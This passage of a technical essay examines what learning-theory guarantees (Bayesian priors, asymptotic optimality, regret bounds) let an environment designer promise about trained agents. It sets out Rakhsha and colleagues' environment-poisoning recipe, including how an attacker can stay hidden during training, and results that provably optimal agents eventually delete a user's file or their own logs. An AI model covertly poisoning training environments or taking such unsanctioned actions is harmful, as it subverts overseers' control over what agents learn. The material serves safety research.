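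Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, under which every policy is optimal for a learner with lifetime m. If there are two actions, 0 and 1, the first m bits of each program on their modified machine serve as a secret key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine switches the learner's action to the other one before passing it to the environment. All keys have equal weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, whatever the learner does. The learner's choices therefore make no difference to its expected reward, and its behavior depends entirely on how its code breaks ties.

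Someone who wants policy π can therefore get it almost as reliably from a Bayesian learner with a suitable prior as from a constant learner.

### Environments without traps, and growing patience

Dogmatic priors depend on traps, so they can't arise if every environment on the learner's list is an *ergodic Markov decision process*. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. The process is ergodic if some policy is certain to visit every state again and again, so no action can have permanent consequences.

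The absence of traps is not enough, because the two-armed example has none and the learner with p = 0.05 still gets stuck. The learner also has to become more patient over time, so that exploring for a fixed period sacrifices an ever smaller share of the remaining reward. Hutter's condition is that γₜ₊₁/γₜ approaches 1. The weights γₜ = 1/t² satisfy it, but geometric weights do not, since their ratio is always γ. Hutter proved that, under both conditions, the Bayesian learner's value converges to the optimal value in every environment on the list, whatever positive weights the prior gives them.

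Suppose p = 0.01 in the two-armed example. A learner with γ = 0.9 never tries the unknown arm. A learner with weights 1/t² pulls the safe arm at first but tries the unknown one at about step 197, when the reward it would lose on one wasted pull has become small enough compared with what it could still gain.

For learners with a long fixed lifetime of m steps, Hutter shows that some policy succeeds in every ergodic process by letting it act at random for about m^(2/3) steps and then follow the best policy for the estimated environment. Ignoring constants, a lifetime of a million steps would include 10,000 random ones, or 1%, and errors in the estimates would reduce the reward by about as much as the random steps do. Because such a policy exists, the Bayesian learner also approaches the optimal average, by the Δ/w(e) argument.

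These conditions do little for the environment designer, because they restrict the learner's list and its discounting, both of which the buyer chooses. Removing every trap from e doesn't help if the buyer's learner still believes traps are possible, because a dogmatic learner never takes the action that would prove it wrong.

### Whether dogmatic priors are unnatural

Leike and Hutter themselves say the machines behind their bad priors should count as unnatural. If a buyer could recognize a natural machine, the designer could limit C to learners that use one.

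For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the standard result that the probabilities any two universal machines assign to data differ by at most a constant factor. The bound on the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence therefore changes only by a constant. The paper counts a prediction as part of its theory only if it holds for every choice of machine.

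An agent's actions don't pass this test. Suppose that on one machine the learner in the two-armed example has p = 1/8, and that on another machine the description of the paying arm is one bit longer. The extra bit halves that description's weight, so p is 1/15 after rescaling. With γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1/11, so the first learner tries the unknown arm immediately and the second never does. In prediction, data keep arriving and eventually outweigh a constant factor, but here that factor determines whether the learner ever gets the relevant data.

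One could require a natural machine to be close to some standard reference machine U. A *compiler* lets one machine run another's programs, and its length in bits measures how far apart the machines are. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the compilers for their two constructions:

| Prior | Bits to run the biased machine on U | Bits to run U on the biased machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
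| Dogmatic, policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

A limit on these lengths would exclude some bad priors. The indifference prior needs a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps. A dogmatic prior needs far fewer. In the last column, it takes 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 20 for ε = 0.000001. The other direction includes the length of π, so a limit could rule out dogmatic attachment to a complicated policy, but not to "do nothing", which has a very short description. The limit is therefore weakest against the simple policies that a designer may have most reason to fear.

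It also assumes that everyone agrees on U. Leike and Hutter point out that it only moves the arbitrary choice from the learner's machine to the reference machine. They discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to avoid any such choice. Müller let machines simulate one another at random, favoring short compilers, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

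*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference machine and measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. It also reports that Ray Solomonoff, who invented the universal prior, found an objective machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. He considered a subjective prior desirable and necessary. This view of prediction is reasonable, but it implies that different buyers will properly use different priors.

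Leike's thesis raises another problem for any test of naturalness that looks only at what a machine computes. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that acts only on programs it can prove never overstate their own value. Leike modifies a universal machine so that it first spends some time searching for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, and outputs an impossible value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the modified machine gives the same outputs as the original. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any programs and has none to act on.

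Recent papers still disagree about how much freedom the choice of prior leaves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI's prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles. It adds that no agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, though AIXI may do worse than others in particular environments. That is true, but the same guarantee holds for a dogmatic AIXI under its dogmatic prior. First principles may favor short descriptions, but they don't determine which machine should be used to measure the length.

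The Legg–Hutter score, which measures an agent's intelligence by its average value under a universal prior, also depends on the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with one prior can score close to the minimum when the score is weighted by another, and that for some priors a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

Meulemans and colleagues accept that AIXI fails under the dogmatic prior, and note that some choices of reference machine make the complexity-based prior itself dogmatic. Their own theory puts the agent inside the world it models, so its beliefs cover its own policy as well as the environment. They prove that a complexity-based prior over such worlds links the two, whichever universal machine defines it. Such an agent's pull of the safe arm can be evidence about the other arm, so p might change without exploration. The theorem doesn't determine the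 direction of the change, so a designer could not rely on it to free a stuck learner.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that even fixing the machine and the weights can fail to determine the policy. Some programs on AIXI's list may stop producing output, so their probabilities for the next observation sum to less than 1. The usual interpretation treats the missing probability as a chance of death, with no reward afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next, and they see no inherent reason for ignorance to make an agent pessimistic.

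In one of their examples, the first action always pays 1. The second pays 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before it pays. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability counts as the chance of death, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3. Another common approach, which goes back to Solomonoff, rescales the remaining predictions to sum to 1. Always taking the second action is then worth 2, so the agent chooses it instead.

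A designer who knows enough about the buyers' priors can still make a true promise. In the two-armed example, every Bayesian learner with γ of at least 0.9 and p above 1/11 tries the unknown arm at the first step, finds that it pays 1 and keeps pulling it. But checking this condition requires a prior that the buyer can write down, which a buyer who trains a neural network seldom has. Meulemans and colleagues suggest leaving the prior alone and adding exploration such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one.

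## Whether asymptotic optimality or consistency is restriction enough

With p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, a Bayesian learner never pulls the unknown arm. The designer could exclude such learners without examining their priors, by requiring that a learner eventually do about as well as any policy could from that point on, whatever environment it is in. In his thesis, Leike compares eight definitions of optimality and concludes that only this one, *asymptotic optimality*, is achievable, non-trivial and independent of a prior.

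### The strong and weak forms

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. Let hₜ be the history before step t, and let V*(e, hₜ) be the optimal value after that history. The *gap* at step t is V*(e, hₜ) − V(π, e, hₜ), where π itself produced the history. A policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, for every e in the class,

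V*(e, hₜ) − V(π, e, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if only the average gap has to shrink:

(1/t) · Σₖ₌₁ᵗ [V*(e, hₖ) − V(π, e, hₖ)] → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

"Policy" has the theorists' sense here, so π includes all of the learning.

Suppose a learner has found that the unknown arm gives reward 1, but still pulls the safe arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These pulls become so rare, with only 20 in the first million steps, that its average gap goes to zero and it meets the weak condition in that environment. It fails the strong one because, with γ = 0.9, each of these pulls lowers the value by 0.05, however late it comes.

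A third version, *asymptotic optimality in mean*, requires the expected gap to go to zero. It allows infinitely many bad mistakes if the probability of making one at step t shrinks to zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither this version nor the weak one implies the other.

If the class contains both versions of the two-armed example, all three conditions exclude the always-safe learner, whose gap stays at 1/2 when the unknown arm gives a reward of 1. They also exclude the random learner, whose gap stays at 1/4.

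If the class contains every computable environment, requiring asymptotic optimality excludes far more than the dogmatic priors, which are specially built to cause trouble. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in that class, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent is, whatever its prior.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of how a reasonable prior fails. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "never" and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, .... With γ = 0.9, trying the second arm at step 0 has an expected value of 0.5875, which is more than the certain 0.5. But once the agent has tried it at step 100 and received 0, one more try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then never tries the second arm again, even if it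 starts giving 1 at step 5,000, whereas an asymptotically optimal learner has to keep trying it.

### A reward behind a run of bad actions

No deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses two actions, up and down. Here is the proof with γ = 0.9.

1. Suppose a deterministic policy π is strongly optimal in every computable environment. One such environment is μ, where up always pays 1/2 and down always pays 0. The best policy in μ takes up forever, for a value of 1/2.
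2. If π took down three times in a row infinitely often in μ, its value just before each run would be at most 0.9³ × 1/2, or about 0.36, and its gap would not go to zero. So there is a step T after which π never takes down three times in a row.
3. Construct ν, which copies μ with one exception. In any run of downs that begins after step T, the third down pays 1, and so does every down from then on. A program for ν only has to store T and the length of the run, so ν is computable.
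4. Run π in ν. It receives the same rewards as in μ and therefore takes the same actions. It never completes the run, and its value after step T is at most 1/2.
5. A policy that took only down from that point would receive 0 twice and then 1 forever, for a value of at least 0.81. The gap of π in ν is therefore at least 0.31 at every step after T, which contradicts step 1.

For other discount functions, the run has to be long enough to hold a quarter of the remaining weight.

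Leike's thesis stresses that this result holds only for deterministic policies. A policy that makes random choices avoids step 2. Suppose it takes down with probability 1/t^(1/3) at step t, independently each time. That is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, so the gap in μ goes to zero. The chance of three downs in a row is about 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy completes infinitely many such runs with probability 1. So there is no step T after which the runs stop, and ν can't be built.

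Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy π is even weakly optimal, because an environment can run π's program to compute its next action and give a reward of 1 only for a different action. They construct an uncomputable agent that, with geometric weights, is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The agent acts as if it were in the first environment on its list that fits its data, except during bursts of exploration.

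The construction fails for a learner whose patience grows too fast. With weights γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), the steps from t to 2t hold about half of the weight that remains at step t. A burst of exploration long enough to reveal what matters then lasts about as long as the learner's whole past. The average gap therefore does not go to zero, and no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. Growing patience helped Bayesian learners in ergodic processes, but it can be harmful in this much larger class.

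### Learners that keep exploring

A Thompson sampler draws an environment from its beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one *effective horizon*, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that hold all but a small share ε of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is 22 steps. In the two-armed example with p = 0.05, each draw has a 1 in 20 chance of being the environment where the unknown arm gives a reward of 1. Safe pulls leave p unchanged, so the sampler first tries the unknown arm on the 20th draw on average, after 19 × 22 = 418 safe pulls. In Leike and colleagues' version, ε shrinks over time, so the sampler follows later draws for longer.

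Leike's thesis explains intuitively why this works. If the sampled environment overestimates the reward available in the true one, following its best policy yields less reward than predicted, which is evidence against it. An environment that underestimates the reward may go untested for a while, but the sampler also keeps drawing environments whose best policies do well in the true one, and the higher rewards are then evidence against the pessimistic one. These draws never stop, because the true environment never loses all its weight.

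Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because the sampler commits to each environment it draws. Leike and colleagues describe environments in which the sampler must take two wrong actions to reach a reward that may not exist. Whenever it takes the first, it is certain to take the second, so its value drops by a fixed amount infinitely often.

*BayesExp*, which Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, explores to gain information. It calculates how much it expects its beliefs to change over one effective horizon under the most informative policy. If that amount is above a threshold, it follows that policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the policy with the highest expected reward. The threshold slowly falls to zero. With p = 0.05, a single pull of the unknown arm resolves the uncertainty about it and yields an expected 0.29 bits of information, so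 BayesExp tries the arm once the threshold is below that.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, remove the commitment. Their agent, *Inq*, considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of which is the most informative plan for m steps. At each step it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with probability

min{1/(m²(m+1)), η × the expected information gain},

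where η is a constant, and otherwise it maximizes expected reward. The caps add up to 1 over all lengths and all expeditions under way. To finish an m-step expedition, Inq has to choose it at random m separate times. Long expeditions are therefore rare, but none is impossible, and at no point is Inq certain to continue with a costly one. Its prior has finite entropy, which means that there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The probability of exploring therefore goes to zero, and the gap does too.

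These three agents all hold beliefs about whole environments, which buyers' systems rarely do. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents an agent, AIQI, that has no model of its environment. It predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each available action, given the history. With a fixed probability τ it chooses at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest prediction. To guarantee a final gap of at most ε, τ can be at most ε(1 − γ)/10. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that allows at most one random choice per thousand steps, and half of those choices would be the unknown arm.

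The proof requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that AIQI's list of possible predictors must include the correct one. The rewards that follow an action depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictor, so the list has to contain a correct description of an agent that uses that same list. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle.

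AIQI's guarantee covers only histories that AIQI itself produces. If another policy chose the earlier actions, AIQI may learn the value each action has when that policy continues, which can differ from its value under good play. Kim and Lee construct cases where some policy would approach the optimum on such a history but AIQI does not come close. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem implies that AIXI would succeed in these cases. The difference matters to the designer because some buyers train on records of what other agents did.

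| Learner | First try of the unknown arm (p = 0.05, γ = 0.9) | Proven result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | After about 418 safe pulls, at 22 steps per draw | Expected gap goes to 0 | True environment is on a countable list |
| BayesExp | When the threshold falls below 0.29 bits | Weak optimality | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | Within 4 steps on average, with η = 1 and information in bits | Strong optimality | Horizon stays bounded, as with geometric weights |
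| AIQI | After about 2,000 steps, if it starts out preferring the safe arm | Gap eventually at most ε | Grain of truth |

Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the paper they cite for this leaves that question open.

Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, looks for what successful explorers have in common. The *exploration potential* after a history h is

EP(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · |V*(ν, h) − V̂(π_ν, h)|.

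Here w(ν | h) is the current weight of environment ν, π_ν is the best policy for ν, and V̂ is the learner's own estimate of a policy's value. In the two-armed example, if the unknown arm pays 1, the best policy is to pull it forever, which has a value of 1. A learner with p = 0.05 estimates this policy's value at 0.05. The safe arm's value is known, so it adds nothing, and the exploration potential is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. It stays at 0.0475 however many times the learner pulls the safe arm, and falls to zero after one pull of the unknown arm.

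If a learner drives this quantity to zero and gradually switches to the policy that its model rates highest, it is asymptotically optimal. Leike also proves the converse, that every learner that is asymptotically optimal in mean drives the quantity to zero. This requires each environment to have a *strongly unique* optimal policy, so that no policy can approach the optimal value while continuing to act differently. Information gain is less closely tied to reward. In Leike's example, three arms give equally noisy rewards that average 0.6, 0.5 and −1. An agent that seeks only information about the environment will keep pulling the third arm, though it soon becomes obvious that this arm is useless.

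### What every learner in the class will do

The designer can now give a guarantee that doesn't depend on any learner's prior. Let C be the set of learners that are strongly optimal in both versions of the two-armed example, and let e be the version where the unknown arm gives reward 1. In e, pulling the safe arm with probability q at some step makes the gap at least 0.05q, and strong optimality requires the gap to go to zero. So for every learner in C, the probability of pulling the unknown arm in e approaches 1. This holds for Inq and for learners with no model, however strongly they initially believed the arm was bad.

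The result extends to environments where mistakes are recoverable. Leike and colleagues call an environment *recoverable* if the share of value lost by following the worst policy for t steps and then switching to the best one shrinks to zero as t grows. They prove that if a learner is asymptotically optimal in mean, its average reward per step in such an environment approaches the best possible. The discount weights must also make the learner more patient over time, because otherwise environments are hardly ever recoverable. Suppose it takes ten unrewarded steps to walk back from a wrong turn. With γ = 0.9, those steps carry 65% of the remaining weight, whether the learner is at step 10 or step 1,000,000. If the learner's horizon keeps growing, the weight on those ten steps eventually becomes negligible.

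In the paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues prove a more alarming result for agents that are strongly optimal in a larger class of environments, namely all computable ones. If the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value close to 1 in the long run, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable policy for k steps would cause the event with probability at least some ε > 0. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible. The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything.

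1. Take any computable policy, any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps m. Suppose the agent follows that policy from that situation for m steps only finitely many times.
2. There is a computable environment that has looked the same as the true one so far, but gives a reward of 1 forever after one more such try.
3. The agent never makes that try, so it behaves the same in both environments. In the imagined one, its value stays clear of 1 although 1 is attainable. This contradicts strong optimality.
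4. So the agent makes infinitely many such tries. If each causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance that the event has still not happened after j tries is at most (1 − ε)ʲ, which goes to zero.

Steps 1 to 3 leave out an induction on m that the full proof needs. For a weakly optimal agent, the same argument covers situations that recur with positive long-run frequency.

The event could be the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its destruction, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it couldn't. Their title, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, refers to destruction and incapacitation.

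The event could also be the deletion of a user's file. Suppose e keeps returning to a situation where some short sequence of commands has at least a 1% chance of deleting one. Every strongly optimal learner will run that sequence infinitely many times. After 500 tries, the chance that no file has been deleted is below 0.7%. So if C is this class, "the trained agent never deletes a file" is false for every learner in it, unless e makes deletion impossible. Very high rewards for good behavior would violate the no-heaven assumption, and could in principle let an agent stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues note that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything anyway.

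Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for the Bayesian agent AIXI to stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and he accepted that he might be missing out forever. They propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor, such as a human. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. But it may never find a better policy that neither its mentor's actions nor its own have revealed.

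### Traps and ties

Asymptotic optimality compares the learner with the best that any policy could do from the same history. Inside a trap, no policy can do well, so the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal even if it actively steers into a "hell" it can't leave.

Suppose the first action in e chooses between two doors. Behind the left door every reward is 0 forever, and behind the right one is the two-armed bandit. A learner that goes left meets the condition from the second step onward, whatever it does. So the designer can promise that a learner will find the better arm if it goes right, but not that it will go right. In a large enough class, the condition even pushes learners towards traps, since one of them might hide a reward.

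Even if the designer builds e without traps, ties can remain. Suppose e has a third arm that also gives reward 1. A strongly optimal learner may settle on either of the arms that give reward 1, alternate between them, or choose between them by a rule that depends on the date. Asymptotic optimality also leaves open any behavior that has no effect on reward. If deleting its log files doesn't change an agent's reward, the agent may delete them or keep them. This is why Leike's converse needs strong uniqueness.

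A small penalty breaks the tie. If each deletion lowers reward by 0.01 and has no compensating benefit, then with γ = 0.9 it lowers value by 0.001, and the probability that a strongly optimal learner deletes logs must go to zero. However, the grader has to detect the deletion. The designer also has to anticipate every behavior that matters, because the learner could still adopt or avoid any behavior that doesn't affect the reward.

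### Any beginning is allowed

Even in an environment with no traps and no ties, asymptotic optimality does not restrict what a learner does in any finite number of steps. Let λ be a learner that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments with geometric weights, π any policy, and n any number of steps. Let σ be the learner that follows π for the first n steps, then discards that history and starts λ from scratch. Then σ is also asymptotically optimal.

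1. Take any computable environment e, and any history h of n steps that π can produce in it. Let e′ be the environment that starts where h leaves off, so that it responds to a later history g exactly as e responds to h followed by g.
2. A program for e′ only needs the program for e and the finite history h. So e′ is computable, and λ is asymptotically optimal in it.
3. After h, σ acts in e exactly as λ acts in e′. Starting n steps later multiplies every geometric weight by γⁿ, and dividing by the total weight cancels this. So σ has the same value in e as λ has in e′, and the optimal values are equal as well.
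4. The gap of σ in e therefore equals the gap of λ in e′, which goes to zero with probability 1 under the strong version. With finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, there are only finitely many histories h, so this holds whichever one occurs.
5. Under the weak version, the first n steps add at most n/t to the average gap at step t, and this also goes to zero. Under the version in mean, the expected gap is an average over finitely many histories, each of which contributes a gap that goes to zero.

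n can be a million or a trillion, and the proof does not depend on what π does. If π leads into a trap, the learner still meets the criterion, because the best value attainable from there is also low.

Under train-then-fix, the designer's promise therefore does not restrict which policy the buyer gets. The promise about the unknown arm was true, but it described only the limit, and training always stops at some finite step. If n is larger than that step, the buyer gets π, however bad it is. So for any finite amount of training and any policy a constant learner could return, some asymptotically optimal learner returns the same policy.

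An ordinary algorithm can behave as if it had a useless first stage, even when no designer has added one. A Thompson sampler with p = 0.000001 needs a million draws on average before it first tries the unknown arm, or about 22 million steps at 22 steps per draw. Throughout that time it is indistinguishable from the always-safe learner, even though it is provably asymptotically optimal.

### Reichenbach's rule and its rivals

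Philosophers met this problem long before reinforcement learning. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach defended induction with an argument about limits. His rule is to estimate the long-run frequency of a kind of event by its frequency so far, so 70 occurrences in 100 trials give an estimate of 0.7. No one can prove in advance that the frequency will approach a limit, but if it does, the estimate will eventually get as close to that limit as anyone likes. Reichenbach therefore argued that a person loses nothing by following the rule.

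The standard objection is that infinitely many other rules converge whenever Reichenbach's does. One rule adds 10/n to the observed frequency after n trials, up to a maximum of 1. It gives 0.8 after 100 trials with 70 occurrences, but after a million trials it differs from Reichenbach's rule by at most 0.00001. Another rule gives 0.2 for the first billion trials, whatever happens, and then switches to the observed frequency. For any finite record and any estimate between 0 and 1, some convergent rule gives that estimate. Reichenbach knew about these alternatives and preferred his own rule because it was simpler. The splice applies the same objection to actions, and an appeal to simplicity faces the same difficulties here as it did with constant learners and universal machines.

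Statisticians use a similar condition, called *consistency*. A method of estimation is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the amount of data grows without limit. Bayesian methods can fail this condition. Lattimore and Hutter compare Orseau's result about AIXI with 1986 results by Diaconis and Freedman, in which Bayesian estimates don't converge to the truth even though the statistician only observes the data and takes no actions. But a method that returns 17 until it has a million data points, and then returns their average, is a consistent estimator of an average. Consistency is therefore useful for rejecting methods, but much less useful for predicting the estimate an accepted method will give from a particular sample.

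Requiring a learner's policies to converge to the optimal policy doesn't determine which policy it has after any given number of iterations. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) treats a learning algorithm as producing a sequence of policies, one per iteration, and defines asymptotic convergence as convergence of that sequence to the optimal policy. Replacing the first million policies with arbitrary ones leaves the limit unchanged.

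Some researchers reserve the word "consistent" for a stronger condition on regret. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes an algorithm for processes in which every state can be reached from every other. Its regret after T steps is about K log T, where K depends on the process. This matches a lower bound that Boone and Maillard had proved for every consistent learner. The rate still describes regret only in the limit. In such a process, a bad first stage of n steps adds at most a fixed amount to the regret, which becomes negligible compared with K log T only when T is enormous. With K = 1 and T = 1,000,000, K log T is about 14, while a bad first stage of 1,000 steps could add up to 1,000 to the regret.

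To rule out arbitrary early behavior, the designer needs a bound that holds after a stated number of steps. Leike and colleagues think concrete convergence rates are probably impossible for classes as large as all computable environments, so such a bound would have to apply to a narrower class.

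## Whether low regret lets a designer choose the policy

Unlike asymptotic optimality, a bound on regret can limit how badly a learner behaves over a stated number of steps. Let R(T) be the most regret a learner can have after T steps. If R(T) = √T, its regret over the first million steps is at most 1,000, so it cannot go through a long useless first stage.

Low regret is also a realistic requirement for a buyer's algorithm. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is usually computationally intractable, but several well-known algorithms provably achieve low regret. The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that researchers therefore prefer theorems about every policy with low regret to theorems about the Bayes-optimal policy alone. Such theorems have the form of the designer's promise, where C is the class of learners whose regret stays below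 R(T).

### Counting departures

Suppose that in e every departure from some target action loses at least Δ in reward. A learner that departs N times then has a regret of at least NΔ. Its regret is at most R(T), so

N ≤ R(T)/Δ.

When the unknown arm in the two-armed example gives a reward of 1, each pull of the safe arm adds 1/2 to the regret. With T = 1,000,000 and a regret bound of R(T) = √T, the learner makes at most 1,000 ÷ 1/2 = 2,000 safe pulls, or 0.2% of the total. This limit holds whatever the learner's initial beliefs and internal workings. If the bound covers only expected regret, as most do, it limits only the expected number of safe pulls.

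A buyer can check such a bound without training in e, because many algorithms have proofs that cover a whole class of environments. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several of these algorithms. One is Exp3, which chooses arms at random, with higher probability for those with higher estimated rewards. With k arms and rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most 2.63√(Tk ln k), whatever sequence of rewards the arms give. For two arms and a million steps, that is about 3,100, so Exp3 makes at most about 6,200 safe pulls on average, or 0.62% of all pulls.

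Researchers call a learner *no-regret* if R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. Like asymptotic optimality, this condition restricts only the limit, so the designer needs the function R(T) itself.

Even an explicit bound limits only the total number of departures, not when they happen. A learner could pull the unknown arm 998,000 times and then the safe arm 2,000 times. Under train-then-fix, a buyer who stopped at step 1,000,000 would get the safe arm, while one who stopped at a random step would get the unknown arm with probability at least 99.8%.

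### Building an environment around a policy

The designer can also choose the target policy by choosing the rewards. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who alters an existing environment to make a learner adopt a policy the attacker has chosen. The attacker knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm. The attack works if the learner either plans optimally or has low regret.

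In their setting, a policy maps finitely many states to actions, and its score ρ is its long-run average reward. Every policy keeps returning to every state. The attacker wants the target policy to score at least ε higher than every other deterministic policy. With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the target only needs to score at least ε higher than its 100 *neighbors*, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state.

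Let ρ† be the target's score. Take the neighbor that chooses action a in state s, and let ρ′ be its score and μ′(s) the share of its time that it spends in s. The attacker lowers the reward for taking a in s by

χ(s, a) = max{0, (ρ′ − ρ† + ε)/μ′(s)}

and leaves the rewards of the target's own actions alone. The numerator is the neighbor's advantage plus the desired margin. Dividing by μ′(s) is necessary because the change affects the neighbor only while it is in s. This recipe works for every target policy, provided that rewards can take any value.

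Suppose an attacker wants learners to pull the safe arm in the two-armed example, although the unknown arm pays 1. There is a single state, so μ′(s) = 1. With ε = 0.1, χ is 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the attacker cuts the unknown arm's reward by that amount, to 0.4. A learner with regret R(T) = √T then pulls the unknown arm at most 1,000 ÷ 0.1 = 10,000 times in a million steps. The attacker changes the reward only on those pulls, so the changes total at most 10,000 × 0.6 = 6,000.

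The attacker could make the largest single change smaller. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it must be at least αχ/2 for the largest χ, where α measures how much the next-state probabilities of different actions overlap. Here α = 1, so the minimum is 0.3. The attacker reaches it by raising the safe arm's reward to 0.8 and lowering the unknown arm's to 0.7, but this changes the reward at every step, for a total of 300,000. An attacker who wants to stay hidden over a long training run is therefore better off leaving the target's rewards alone.

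With many states, a departure can also affect later rewards by moving the learner somewhere else. The bound on expected departures becomes

(μ_max/ε) · (expected regret + 2‖V‖),

where μ_max is the largest μ′(s) for any neighbor, and ‖V‖ is the most that the starting state can add to or subtract from the target policy's total reward. With one state this reduces to R(T)/ε.

An attacker who can change only the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state, has a harder task. If every state and action gives the same reward, no change of dynamics can make one policy better than another. Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for success. Roughly, wherever the target action isn't already better than a rival action by the required margin, its immediate reward and expected later reward must together exceed those of the rival action followed by a move to the worst state. The required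 margin grows with the time the target policy takes to travel between states. The attacker then makes the rival actions more likely to lead to that worst state.

Their main experiment uses a chain of four states with two actions, left and right, which work as intended 90% of the time. The target policy is to go right in every state. Attacks that changed rewards always succeeded, but attacks that changed dynamics became impossible once ε exceeded 0.85. They also attacked a learner running UCRL, a standard low-regret algorithm, without using knowledge of how it works. The learner came to follow the target policy, and when the attack left that policy's own rewards and transitions alone, the average change it made per step fell toward zero. They tested no other learning algorithm, so the evidence that the attack works across learners comes from the theorem.

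A longer version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), lets the attacker change rewards and dynamics together, which requires less change overall. It also covers learners that discount future rewards, such as Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state. For these learners, it uses the number of clearly suboptimal steps instead of regret.

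A designer who builds an environment from scratch has an easier job than an attacker because the designer has nothing to hide. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the action matches the target policy and 0 otherwise. The best attainable reward is then 1 per step, so the learner's regret equals the number of times it departs from the target policy. A learner with R(T) = √T departs at most 1,000 times in a million steps. But the designer has to be able to recognize the right action in every state to assign these rewards, and so must already have the policy, at least in a form that can check answers.

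The environment therefore fixes nearly all of what learners with a known regret bound do in training. This lets an honest designer choose the policy, but it gives the same power to anyone who can edit the grader. They could install a policy in every low-regret learner that trains there, without knowing which algorithm each uses.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) gives a related result for several learners at once. A mediator pays the players of a game to move them to a chosen equilibrium. The mediator knows the game, but knows nothing about how the players choose except a bound on their regret. Steering is impossible if total payments over all rounds have a fixed limit.

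### When the learner's features get in the way

The recipe for rewards assumes that the learner can respond to any pattern of rewards. Many learners describe each state and action by a list of numerical features and assume that reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the actions are doses of 1, 2 and 3, and the learner assumes that reward changes linearly with the dose. The reward for a dose of 2 is then the average of the other two, so no rewards that fit this assumption can make 2 the unique best choice.

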